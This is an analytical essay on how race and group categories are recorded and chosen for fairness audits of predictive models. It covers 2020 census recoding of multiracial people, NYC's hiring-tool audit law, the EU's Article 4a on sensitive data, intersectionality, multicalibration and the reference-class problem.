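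### The multiracial count of 2020

The census put the multiracial share of the US population at 2.9 percent in 2010 and 10.2 percent in 2020. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that most of this growth came from new procedures. The American Community Survey had estimated the share at 3.4 percent in 2019, so it would have had to triple in a year to reach the 2020 census figure.

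The US Census Bureau changed two things in 2020. Its form asked people who ticked white or black to write in their "origins" as well. A program then checked up to six of these origins against the ticked boxes and, when an origin did not fit, added a race to the person's response.

| Box ticked | Origin written in | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|
| White | Argentina | White and some other race |
| Black | Dominican Republic | Black and some other race |
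| White | South Africa | White and black |
| White | English, German, Cherokee | White and American Indian |

The program also recorded people as Hispanic if they wrote in a Latin American origin, even when they had answered that they were not Hispanic.

The pattern by age supports Starr and Pao's explanation. Between 2010 and 2020, the multiracial count rose by almost 700 percent among people aged 65 or more and by over 450 percent among those aged 45 to 64, but by less among younger people. More births to mixed couples, or a new willingness to tick two boxes, should have raised the count most among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010. The number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, accounting for roughly 70 percent of the whole increase. In the American Community Survey, where the bureau also used the new methods, the number of Hispanics recorded as white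 alone fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2021, while the number recorded as "white and some other race" grew about eightfold.

It is harder to say how much of the growth is real, because the bureau has not published what the counts would have been under the old procedures. Starr and Pao had to use the survey's separate ancestry question, with up to two coded answers per person, as a stand-in for the origins people wrote in. The stand-in works poorly for Native Americans. The largest increase in people recorded as white and Native was among those with no Native ancestry in either answer, perhaps because they mentioned Native ancestry only further down a longer list of origins.

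*The “Rise” of Multiracials* uses birth cohorts to address the question. People born in the same years should report about the same races from one survey to the next, so real growth should appear mainly between cohorts. The paper finds such growth, particularly among Asian and black Americans, but attributes most of the increase to new data processing, which doubled multiracial identification overall and multiplied it by seven among Hispanics. If the new processing also doubled the census figure, that figure would have been about 5 percent without it, somewhat more than the survey's 3.4 percent for 2019.

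The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) is more cautious, concluding only that the changes in format and coding appeared to contribute to a substantial increase. The bureau defended its count in January 2025 by saying that millions more people had given several responses to the race question in 2020 than in 2010, according to Newsday. That is a weak defense if "responses" includes the written origins that the new form asked for. Margo Anderson, a historian who served on the National Academies panel, told the Associated Press she was frustrated that outsiders still cannot know the effect of the changes (Fortune, 2025). There is strong evidence that procedures account for most of the increase, but nobody outside the bureau can calculate their exact share.

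### What recoding does to a guarantee

Suppose a developer calibrates a score on 1,000 people whose race was recorded in this way, and that a third of those recorded as multiracial had ticked two boxes themselves (about the ratio of 3.4 to 10.2 percent).

| | People | Outcome rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked two or more races | 100 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Ticked only white, recorded as multiracial | 200 | 20% | 0.30 |
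| Ticked only white, recorded as white | 700 | 20% | 0.20 |

The 300 people recorded as multiracial have an outcome rate of 30 percent, so the score is calibrated for both recorded groups. But it is 20 points too low for the people who call themselves multiracial. The 900 who call themselves white have an average score of 0.22, only 2 points above their outcome rate of 20 percent. Coverage can go wrong in the same way. If prediction sets cover 70 percent of the first row and 100 percent of the second, the recorded group has exactly 90 percent coverage.

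The bound of Bharti and colleagues is too loose to be useful here. If recoding explained the whole difference between 3.4 and 10.2 percent, the recorded label, treated as a proxy for the person's own answer, would be wrong for 6.8 percent of the population. For a predictor with a mean squared error of 0.16, the bound would then allow an average error of 0.068/0.034 = 2 among self-described multiracial people, although no error can exceed 1.

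These data create two further problems. If a model were trained on the 2019 survey and tested on the 2021 survey, the "white alone" group in the test data would have far fewer Hispanic members, although the population had barely changed. That difference alone might explain a drop in calibration between the two years. Researchers also often weight their samples to match census totals, as Starr and Pao point out, but few of them recode race the way the bureau does. If 34 people in a calibration sample of 1,000 tick two boxes, weighting them up to 10.2 percent triples their influence on a shared threshold. The sample still contains only 34 such people, and they now represent millions of people who ticked one box.

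The simplest protection is to keep each person's original answer alongside the processed one. The family of groups can then include both the group defined by the original answers and the one defined by the processed answers, since groups may overlap. A developer who collects race directly can do this, but users of the 2020 census cannot, because the Census Bureau has not released people's full original answers.

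### Whose answer counts, and when

Starr and Pao distinguish between having mixed ancestry, identifying as mixed and being seen by others as mixed. A white immigrant from South Africa may have no African ancestry, identify as white and be seen as white, but the 2020 program would still have recorded her as partly black. Someone with a distant Cherokee ancestor has mixed ancestry, but it may not affect how he thinks of himself or how a loan officer treats him.

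Census takers used to decide people's race themselves. When the bureau fully adopted a mail-in census in 1970, it began to rely on respondents to report their race, and in 1994 it described race as the group with which people "most closely identify". The answers are still not always self-reported, because the person who fills in the form also answers for the rest of the household.

People's own answers can change too. Liebler and colleagues (2017), whose work Starr and Pao cite, linked responses across censuses and found that some people report a different race or ethnicity from one census to the next, which they call "churning races". Suppose 100 people reported belonging to a group when a developer set its threshold, but by the time the system is in use, 20 of them no longer do and 20 others have joined. If the newcomers are harder to predict than those who left, the group's coverage falls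 even though nobody's circumstances have changed, and it can rise if they are easier to predict. A developer who sees only the second set of answers could mistake either shift for a change in people's circumstances.

### How official statistics count multiracial people

Federal standards issued in 1977 allowed each person one race. In the 1990s, a small movement, led mostly by white mothers with black husbands, campaigned for a multiracial category. Civil rights groups feared that it would shrink the existing categories and weaken enforcement. Under the compromise, in use since the 2000 census, people can mark one or more races. For legal purposes, the government counts someone who marks white and one minority race as a member of that minority. About 2 percent of the population marked more than one race in 2000, so the choice of counting rule made little difference at first.

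The table shows where someone who ticks black and white, and is not Hispanic, appears under different rules.

| Rule | Counted as black | Counted as white | Counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One race alone | No | No | No |
| Alone or in combination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two or more races | No | No | Yes, with all other mixtures |
| Specific combinations | No | No | Yes, as black and white |
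| Civil rights allocation | Yes | No | No |
| Bridging | In part | In part | No |

The "alone or in combination" categories count people under every race they report, so they can add up to more than 100 percent. A "two or more races" category keeps the total at 100 percent but groups people who have little in common. Starr and Pao call it a mix of radically different mixes, because it puts people who are Asian and white in the same group as multiracial black people. Specific combinations are more informative, but many include very few people.

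Bridging made data in the new format comparable with older records that allowed only one race. Statisticians estimated how likely people who reported a given combination of races were to choose each one if they had to pick. If 60 percent of people who report both black and white would pick black, 100 such people add 60 to the black count and 40 to the white count. These fractional group weights are probabilities of giving a particular answer, which someone could check by asking the question, and they do not measure ancestry.

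Recoding also complicates the civil rights allocation. If a man ticks only white and writes in South Africa, recoding makes him white and black, and the legal rule then counts him in the black population. Starr and Pao warn that these two changes could cause problems in redistricting and in the benchmarks used to enforce employment law. The New York City Department of City Planning's *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* examines how growth in the multiracial category affects the counts of people who are only black or only white.

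The census of England and Wales avoids some of these choices by asking for a single ethnic group and listing mixed groups, such as "White and Asian", among the options. People choose a combination themselves, so analysts don't need a rule to assign them to one afterwards. But the list names only a few combinations, and everyone else with a mixed background shares one residual category.

### The 2024 US revision

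The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) changed the federal standards again. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) lists the main requirements: one combined question on race and ethnicity instead of two, a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and more detailed answers within each category.

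Starr and Pao describe a 2015 test of such a question. The share of Hispanics classed as white alone fell from about half to 19 percent, because about 70 percent of them chose Hispanic and nothing else. The table shows the shares of all respondents in four categories, alone or in combination.

| | Two questions | Combined question |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Black | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Hispanic | 11.3% | 12.5% |
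| Some other race | 10.2% | 1.5% |

The "alone or in combination" counts look fairly stable, apart from "some other race", but the multiracial count changes with the definition and the wording of the instruction. About 30 percent of Hispanics in the test were multiracial if ticking Hispanic and white is enough to qualify, compared with 5.5 percent if only the older racial categories count. Changing the instruction from "mark one or more" to "mark all that apply" raised the share of all respondents with several categories from 12.1 to 13.1 percent. An auditor who wants comparable groups over time should probably use the "alone or in combination" counts and avoid the multiracial total.

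The revision is in force but its future is uncertain. The directive is meant to make race and ethnicity comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026), which requires agencies to switch at roughly the same time. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the new standards remained in effect but postponed the deadlines. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that Trump officials were considering not using the new categories. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans. Agencies must collect data in the new format by September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. Until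 then, a developer who combines federal datasets may find the same person assigned to different groups.

### New York City's list of groups

Some laws specify the group family directly. Local Law 144 (New York City, 2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The test must cover the sex, race and ethnicity categories on the federal EEO-1 form. *The Rules of the City of New York* also requires the auditor to test combinations of sex with race and ethnicity.

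For each category, the auditor divides its selection rate by that of the most selected category, which gives an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The rule includes an example with these figures:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
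| All Asian applicants | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |

The crossed categories show a gap for Asian women that is barely visible for women overall or for Asian applicants overall. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. Like their subgroup fairness, the audit compares how often a tool selects people. It does not check whether the selected people later did well, so a badly calibrated tool can pass.

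The rule gives each person one racial or ethnic category. Hispanic applicants count only as Hispanic, whatever their race, and everyone else with more than one race goes into "Two or More Races". The category for black applicants therefore leaves out people who are black and Hispanic or black and white. In the city's example, the tool selected 96 of 213 applicants of two or more races, or 45 percent. If 100 of the 213 were part black and the tool selected 30 of those, the rate for the other 113 would be 58 percent, but the audit would still show only the combined rate of 45 percent.

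An auditor may leave out of the impact ratios any category with less than 2 percent of the data, although its size and selection rate must still appear in the results. Because the cut-off is a share, it separates reliable figures from noise poorly, and a minimum number of people would be a better rule. The same example has 41 Native American applicants, who make up 1.6 percent and could be excluded. The city's other example has 168 applicants, so four Pacific Islander women are enough to pass the threshold, even though one different decision would change their rate by 25 percentage points.

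The audit's calculations exclude people whose sex or race is unknown. In the first example there are 250 of them, about six times as many as the Native American applicants. The auditor has to report how many there are, but not how often the tool selected them.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, the law does not require employers to take any particular action on the audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

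The federal form that supplies the categories may disappear. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers each year. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2 to 1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The commission argued that it does not need the data to enforce the law and that the burden on employers outweighs the benefit. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) stressed that existing duties continue unless a final rule ends them. If a final rule does end them, the city's law will refer to categories that employers no longer have to report, and the city will probably need to write its own list.

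### Laws that limit the data

New York requires auditors to use data on race, while US lenders generally may not record it for credit cards or car loans. An audit of this lending therefore has to rely on proxies, which have the limits described earlier. European law permits organisations, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to look for bias.

In the EU, organisations may process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health, only on limited grounds. Age and sex are not special categories, so a developer can audit a system's results for older women more easily than for an ethnic minority or disabled people. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception to these limits for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop systems for uses such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it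 to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Its preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from services.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
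- Access is restricted and documented, with strong security such as pseudonymisation.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A developer checking calibration within ethnic groups has a good argument on the first condition. Kallus and colleagues proved that separate datasets on outcomes and on membership, however large, usually cannot determine a gap between groups. The conditions on access and deletion are harder to combine with a good audit. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent a company from giving an outside auditor the records, whereas the auditor in New York's example works with applicant data from several employers. If a company corrects a score this year and deletes the data, it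 may have to collect people's ethnicity again to check next year whether the correction still works, and people may give a different answer.

The two EU data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review, and the final text kept that standard. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The final text supports part of this complaint, because it states that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias. A deployer can therefore comply with Article 4a without collecting the data, but it then will not learn whether its scores are wrong for disabled people.

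## Arguments about who should define the groups

Whoever defines the groups decides whose errors count. New York City wrote the list for hiring tools, while the EU's Article 4a lets each organisation decide whether to look for bias at all. Scholars disagree about who should choose the groups, and some doubt that any list can capture the injustice that motivates it.

### Legislators and courts

The main advantage of a legal list is accountability. Voters can remove the people who wrote it, and every company has to test the same groups, so no developer can leave out a group that its model serves badly. Such laws also cover more people than the phrase "protected group" suggests. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), everyone has a race and a sex, so the question is what kinds of treatment the law forbids on those grounds.

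Legal lists of protected groups change slowly. Kong (2022) notes in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that sexual orientation and gender identity are recent additions to US anti-discrimination law. An audit based on the legal categories of 1990 would have had no reason to check a score for gay applicants. Courts can shorten the delay, as the US Supreme Court did in 2020 when it ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the ban on sex discrimination in employment covers both characteristics. But people have to know they were harmed before they can sue, and they rarely learn that a score was wrong on average for people like them. A legal list therefore works better as a minimum than as the whole family of groups to check.

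### Developers and domain experts

Specialists often know which differences between people affect an outcome. The Clalit researchers defined groups by age, sex, immigration history and socioeconomic status. In their COVID-19 model, they left out groups defined by existing illnesses because they distrusted the data. A legislature could hardly make such decisions for every disease.

But developers also benefit from a favourable audit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) shows how the subgroup measure of Kearns and colleagues can reward developers for having little data on a group. Suppose a model is right about 15 percent of a group's members and 85 percent of people overall. The measure multiplies this gap of 0.7 by the group's share of the data, which gives 0.007 if the share is 1 percent and 0.14 if it is 20 percent. With a tolerance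 of 0.05, the model passes in the first case and fails in the second. Using the group's share of the population instead of the dataset would remove this incentive, although the measure would still allow larger gaps for small groups.

Developers may also overlook groups unintentionally. Kong argues that teams made up mostly of white men are less likely to notice who is missing from their data. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state and defend their choice of racial categories, which few do. They asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who analysed the COMPAS scores from Broward County, how the county had classified defendants by race, and he did not know. Chouldechova and many others have used data from the same county, so the best-known dispute about calibration relies on groups that its participants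 cannot fully define.

### The people concerned

People affected by a system can notice failures that its records do not show. Kong quotes Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person, on body scanners at US airports. The officer must select "male" or "female" before each scan, and the scanner compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock's body differs from both norms, so either choice sets off an alarm. An auditor who compared false alarms between men and women would not find the problem, because the data contain no third category.

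Letting people help define their own groups raises the question of who speaks for each group. In the 1990s, campaigners for a multiracial census category faced opposition from civil rights organisations that also represented people of colour. Consultation may favour whichever side is better organised, and some groups have no organisation to represent them.

Relying on what people say about themselves also creates a technical problem. Hanna and colleagues cite research showing that racial self-identification can change after an arrest. Suppose 100 people in a group have a predicted arrest risk of 0.30, and 30 of them are later arrested. If five other people begin to identify with the group after their own arrests, the recorded rate becomes 35 out of 105, or 33 percent, and a calibrated score appears too low. An auditor can avoid this by using answers people gave before the outcome was known.

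None of this weakens the case for letting affected people add groups to a list. Costanza-Chock can show that an audit needs another category without representing all nonbinary travellers. Participation seems less suited to removing groups, since the people who would lose protection may not be taking part.

### Leaving the choice to an algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose protecting every large enough group that a simple rule can identify, and both MCGrad and the method of Xu and colleagues search for groups automatically. With these approaches, nobody has to foresee which groups will need protection. In one of Kong's examples, a company's Asian male employees with work visas and East Coast degrees mostly succeeded, while those with US citizenship and West Coast degrees mostly did not. No law or campaign is likely to name the second group, but a search through recorded features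 could find it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues emphasise that the groups need not depend on sensitive attributes.

An algorithm that searches for groups can use only what the data contain. If everyone is recorded as "male" or "female", no rule can pick out nonbinary people unless other features happen to identify them. Someone must also choose the outcome, the complexity of the rules and the minimum group size, so leaving the groups to an algorithm gives much of the authority back to the developer.

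Kong regards the size limit as a new form of gerrymandering, because a group may be rare in the data due to the oppression it faces, and calling it statistically meaningless adds to its exclusion. Gohar and Cheng share this concern and want more stakeholders to help define fairness. But the limit has a statistical basis. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a group found by a search, the gap between measured and true coverage shrinks only with the square root of the group's size and grows with the complexity of the search. An auditor is therefore justified in refusing to certify coverage for a tiny group, but not in dropping the group from the report or declining to collect more data on it.

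An automatic search also treats socially meaningless groups the same as oppressed ones. This does little harm when a developer is correcting a score, because adding groups to the family takes few extra examples, and people in a socially meaningless group, such as renters with two credit cards, deserve accurate scores too. But it makes real errors harder for an auditor to detect, because the more groups an auditor tests, the larger a gap must be to distinguish it from chance. The table assumes a group of 500 people with a predicted rate of 30 percent. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5 percent risk of a false alarm by the number of tests.

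| Groups tested | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| This group alone | 4.0 points |
| 90 groups (sex, age and race) | 7.1 points |
| 77,520 groups (any four of 20 attributes) | 10.2 points |

If a score is wrong by 6 points for 500 Black women, an audit of that group alone would probably detect the error, while a search through 77,520 groups would probably dismiss it as noise. The correction for testing many groups is stricter than necessary when the groups overlap heavily, but any valid method needs a stricter threshold than a single test does. An auditor should therefore first test a short list of named groups, using the usual threshold for a list of that length, and search for unnamed groups separately.

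Some researchers would replace official racial categories with ones an algorithm derives from data. Benthall and Haynes, for example, proposed "race-like" categories based on patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that race affects people's lives because others sort them by it, and a new category cannot substitute for that process. Segregation may also be a poor guide to race in courts or workplaces, and people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. Their objection has less force against a search that adds groups without replacing the old ones, as long as nobody mistakes the results for social groups. Xu and colleagues' network, for instance, gives each person a probability of belonging to the group it has found. A value of 0.5 describes how the network selects people with poor coverage, not anyone's identity.

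### What intersectionality was meant to describe

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" to describe how racism and sexism combine in the lives of Black women. In a study of help for victims of domestic violence, she found that services designed around the experience of white middle-class women did little for many women of colour. Poverty, child care, discrimination by employers and a lack of translated information combined to keep these women from leaving abusive partners.

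Computer scientists usually interpret intersectionality as a requirement that some statistic be roughly equal across subgroups such as Black women and white men. Kong argues that this interpretation replaces intersecting systems of oppression with intersecting attributes. On her account, Black women face oppression because racism and sexism shape what it means to be a Black woman, and dividing the data into smaller subgroups does not address racism or sexism.

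Finer groups can still provide evidence that something is wrong. Kong herself describes Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. An audit by sex or skin colour alone would have understated the problem. But the error rates do not show why the training images contained so few Black women. To explain that, Kong looks at who collects the images, what they think of as a typical face, and whom technology companies employ.

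Her criticism applies even more strongly to multicalibration than to the equal selection rates she discusses. In her main example, a company trains a hiring algorithm to predict which applicants will stay for four years and win a promotion. The company has hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many of them have left. If the success rate is 10 percent for Asian women and 40 percent for white men, a multicalibrated score must reflect that difference, and adding Asian women to the group family only makes the score reproduce the company's past treatment of them more precisely. Equal selection rates would at least give them the same chance of being hired. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they aim to prevent discrimination that arises when an algorithm analyses data, not bias already in the data.

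Kong also doubts that equal rates are enough. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy programme and it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1 percent of philosophy PhDs in the United States, compared with 13.4 percent of the population. Kong thinks fairness may require a higher admission rate for Black women to undo the effects of past exclusion. This is a judgement about how a university should allocate its places, and one can accept it and still want accurate predictions. A calibrated score could inform such a policy, as long as nobody treats the score as the measure of what applicants deserve.

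Multicalibration across intersections addresses only a small part of the injustice that Crenshaw described, because it can show that a predictor underestimates Black women but not that society treats them badly.

### Which intersections matter

Even someone who wants only accurate scores has to stop dividing groups somewhere. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which makes 2,592 combinations before adding age. Kong considers 30 yes-or-no attributes, which make more than a billion. She argues that researchers must either keep splitting until they are left with individuals or choose a stopping point that someone else can call arbitrary.

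The first option is harder than multicalibration's sample requirements suggest. At a tolerance of 0.05, the rates given earlier imply that a billion groups need only about 8,300 more examples than a single group. But their average share of the population would be less than a billionth, so the tolerance would permit errors of any size in most of them, leaving those groups unprotected even though the developer had listed them.

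The second option is more defensible than Kong's dilemma suggests, because a choice that people can dispute may still have good reasons behind it. Her own view points to one such reason, which is that an intersection matters more if institutions have treated its members badly because of that combination of traits. By this test, Asian women at the company have a stronger claim to attention than Asian men from West Coast universities, whose low success rate might be a coincidence. The test requires historical and political judgement, and people will disagree about hard cases, but they will know what kind of evidence is relevant.

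Himmelreich and colleagues ask what requirements any acceptable measure must meet. Their main moral requirement, minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for groups that have suffered discrimination. They also propose judging a model by whether it performs well enough for each group rather than equally well for all. Guarantees of at least 90 percent coverage in every group already take this form.

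A standard of "well enough" still needs a rule for groups with little data, and Himmelreich and colleagues offer two. Until the data show otherwise, the optimist presumes that the model is good enough and the pessimist presumes that it is not. The table shows both rules applied to a group in which the model is right 80 percent of the time, when the required accuracy is 75 percent.

| People in the group | Range of plausible accuracy | Optimist | Pessimist |
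|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% to 93% | Passes | Fails |
| 100 | 73% to 87% | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 | 78% to 82% | Passes | Passes |

The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, while the optimist's rule can discourage it. But with 2,592 groups, a pessimist would probably never approve a model, because some groups will have only a handful of members. The pessimist's rule therefore seems practical only for a fairly short list, which again requires a judgement about which groups matter. Under the optimist's rule, even if every group were exactly at the required level, about 130 of the 2,592 would fail by chance unless the auditor corrected for the number of tests.

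### Race and gender as social positions

Datasets store race and sex as facts about a person, like height. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands what race and sex are. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of some separate inner property. One Catholic may stop attending Mass without changing what "Catholic" means, but the meaning would change if the Church abolished both Mass and the papacy.

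Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got a place. The gap disappeared when statisticians compared men and women within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. A common analysis treats sex as one cause and choice of department as a separate step. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association between men and mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so one cannot remove it and study the effect of sex "on its own".

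Hanna and colleagues make a similar argument about race, which they describe as a relation between people and institutions. In their view, race is socially constructed but still real, because it plainly affects health, wealth and policing. They want researchers to keep measuring race but to treat each measurement as a product of a particular time, place and purpose.

An auditor who accepts this view can still use group weights to check whether scores are right for people whom employers treat as Black. But the view undermines the idea that each person has one true weight that better data would reveal. In an example adapted from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Clara rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. She might count as half Catholic in a survey of belief. But if an employer who dislikes Catholics finds her baptism record, she faces the same treatment as a devout Catholic,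 so her weight in an audit of that employer should be 1.

### Who may say that someone is half a member

Fractional group membership has an ugly history. Hanna and colleagues note that US censuses in the late 19th century, influenced by eugenics, used the categories "quadroon" and "octoroon" for people with one quarter or one eighth Black ancestry. Laws still use "blood quantum", a fraction of Native American ancestry, to determine who can belong to a tribe. In both cases, an institution computed a fraction and attached consequences to it. A developer who uses a family tree to assign someone a weight of 0.25 also computes such a fraction, so the purpose of the weight matters.

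Hanna and colleagues adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of things that "race" can refer to, and match each with the outcomes it can help explain. The race a person identifies with suits research on voting and social networks, and the race they tick on a form suits population statistics. The race that others see suits research on discrimination. Here they distinguish between what strangers see at a glance, which matters for racial profiling, and what people infer from an accent or a surname, which matters more for jobs and housing. They leave out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" to describe it. The table extends their approach to fractional weights and adds ancestry for the medical cases where it matters.

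| Ground for the weight | Harm it suits | What 0.5 could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Services or statistics that ignore how people see themselves | She divides herself equally between two groups |
| Ancestry | Wrong estimates of inherited disease | Half of her recent ancestors came from the group |
| Treatment by others | Discrimination | Half of the people who deal with her take her for a member |

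These grounds can give different weights to the same person. Consider a man with one Black and one white parent who calls himself mixed and has a surname common among white Americans. If eight in ten strangers see him as Black, his weight for the group "Black" should be 0.8 in an audit of police stops. It should be close to zero in an audit of discrimination by an online lender that sees only names, and 0.5 might be a reasonable starting point for estimating an inherited risk. For a question about his identity, the right answer is "mixed", treated as a category of its own rather than as partial membership in another group.

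Treatment by others gives the most defensible fractions, because an auditor can test them by showing a person's photograph to ten raters and counting how many place the person in the group. The resulting weight describes only the raters' judgments, so the person remains free to describe themselves differently. Raters in another city may also see the person differently, as Hanna and colleagues note, so the auditor has to choose raters who resemble the officials or employers in question. The strength of self-description is that only the person can supply it. If someone declines to split their membership into fractions, the auditor should not do it for them, and can count them as a full member of both groups, since groups may overlap.

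### The reference-class problem

All these positions assume that once somebody has chosen the groups, a decision maker can learn what to believe about a person from a calibrated score. Philosophers have long known of an obstacle called the reference-class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different outcome rates, and nothing in the rates determines which one is that person's risk. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of Alice, whose chance of dying within a year depends on whether one groups her by age and blood pressure alone or also by weight, job and marital status. If one uses everything known about her, she is the only member of her group, so there is no rate to measure.

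In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) uses the problem to argue against a popular defence of calibration. Many philosophers and lawyers say that if a score is calibrated within racial groups, it "means the same thing" for people of every race. Hu imagines eight equally sized groups, defined by race, age and sex, in which everyone has a score of 8, which here means a risk of 80 percent. The score is calibrated for each race, each age and every combination of the two, but not for men or women separately. One member is Emily, a white woman aged 20.

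| Emily counted as | Outcome rate at her score |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| A woman | 67.5% |
| A white woman | 65% |
| A white woman aged 20 | 70% |

Multicalibration helps here. Suppose these eight groups are the whole population and the family contains only the two races, two ages and two sexes. The correction algorithm first changes the score to 0.675 for women and 0.925 for men. Among women, the outcome rate is 70 percent for Black women and 65 percent for white women, so the new scores are wrong by race, and correcting them makes them wrong by age. After the algorithm fixes that too, Emily's score is 0.70, the rate for white women aged 20, although the family contains no combinations of race, age and sex. But with a tolerance of 0.02, the algorithm would stop after the first step and leave Emily's score at 0.675, because the remaining error for each race and age is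 only 0.0125.

Hu replies that this only postpones the problem. Emily may also have a disability, and the rate among disabled 20-year-old white women may be different again. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for every person, we could look up its rate and would not need calibration to interpret scores.

Roth and colleagues concede that two multicalibrated predictors can disagree widely about individuals, but they show that the disagreement need not last. Suppose that for 1,000 people, one model predicts an average risk of 0.7 and the other 0.4. At least one of these averages must be wrong. If the actual outcome rate is 0.5, lowering the first model's scores for these people by 0.2 and raising the second's by 0.1 makes both models more accurate. The parties then look for another large group on which the models disagree.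 As in the multicalibration algorithm, the corrections must end, and the two models then agree about nearly everyone.

This gives critics a way to challenge a score without first naming a group, since the group can be defined as the people whom the two models score differently. Critics need a rival model and data that both sides accept, so the method doesn't help someone who thinks that arrest records measure policing instead of crime. Agreement between the models also doesn't prove that their scores are true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one where God decided in advance, at random, which days would be wet. No one could tell the two worlds apart from outcomes alone.

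The models will still disagree about a few people, one of whom Roth and colleagues call Kasey. They suggest that, because such cases are rare, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. That seems a sensible way to handle the remaining uncertainty, although Kasey may belong to a small group whose members the models regularly disagree about.

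Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a choice of category, and rejects the search for a person's one true risk. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with the same genetic mutation, but other doctors might have used another category. Höltgen considers a set of predictions useful if it is calibrated on groups of cases that matter equally to the person deciding.

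For example, suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $10,000 and 100 of $50,000, predicts a 10 percent default rate for each, and loses the full amount of every loan that defaults. If five of the small loans and 15 of the large ones default, the overall default rate is 10 percent, as predicted. But the lender loses $800,000 instead of the expected $600,000. Predictions calibrated for each loan size would have put the expected loss at $800,000.

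This is a good account of what a probability is for, and it explains why no group has to be the right one for every purpose. It also makes the choice of groups depend on whose interests count. The lender's losses give it a reason to check calibration by loan size, but not by race or disability. An applicant who loses a home because the score was too low for people like her would choose different groups.
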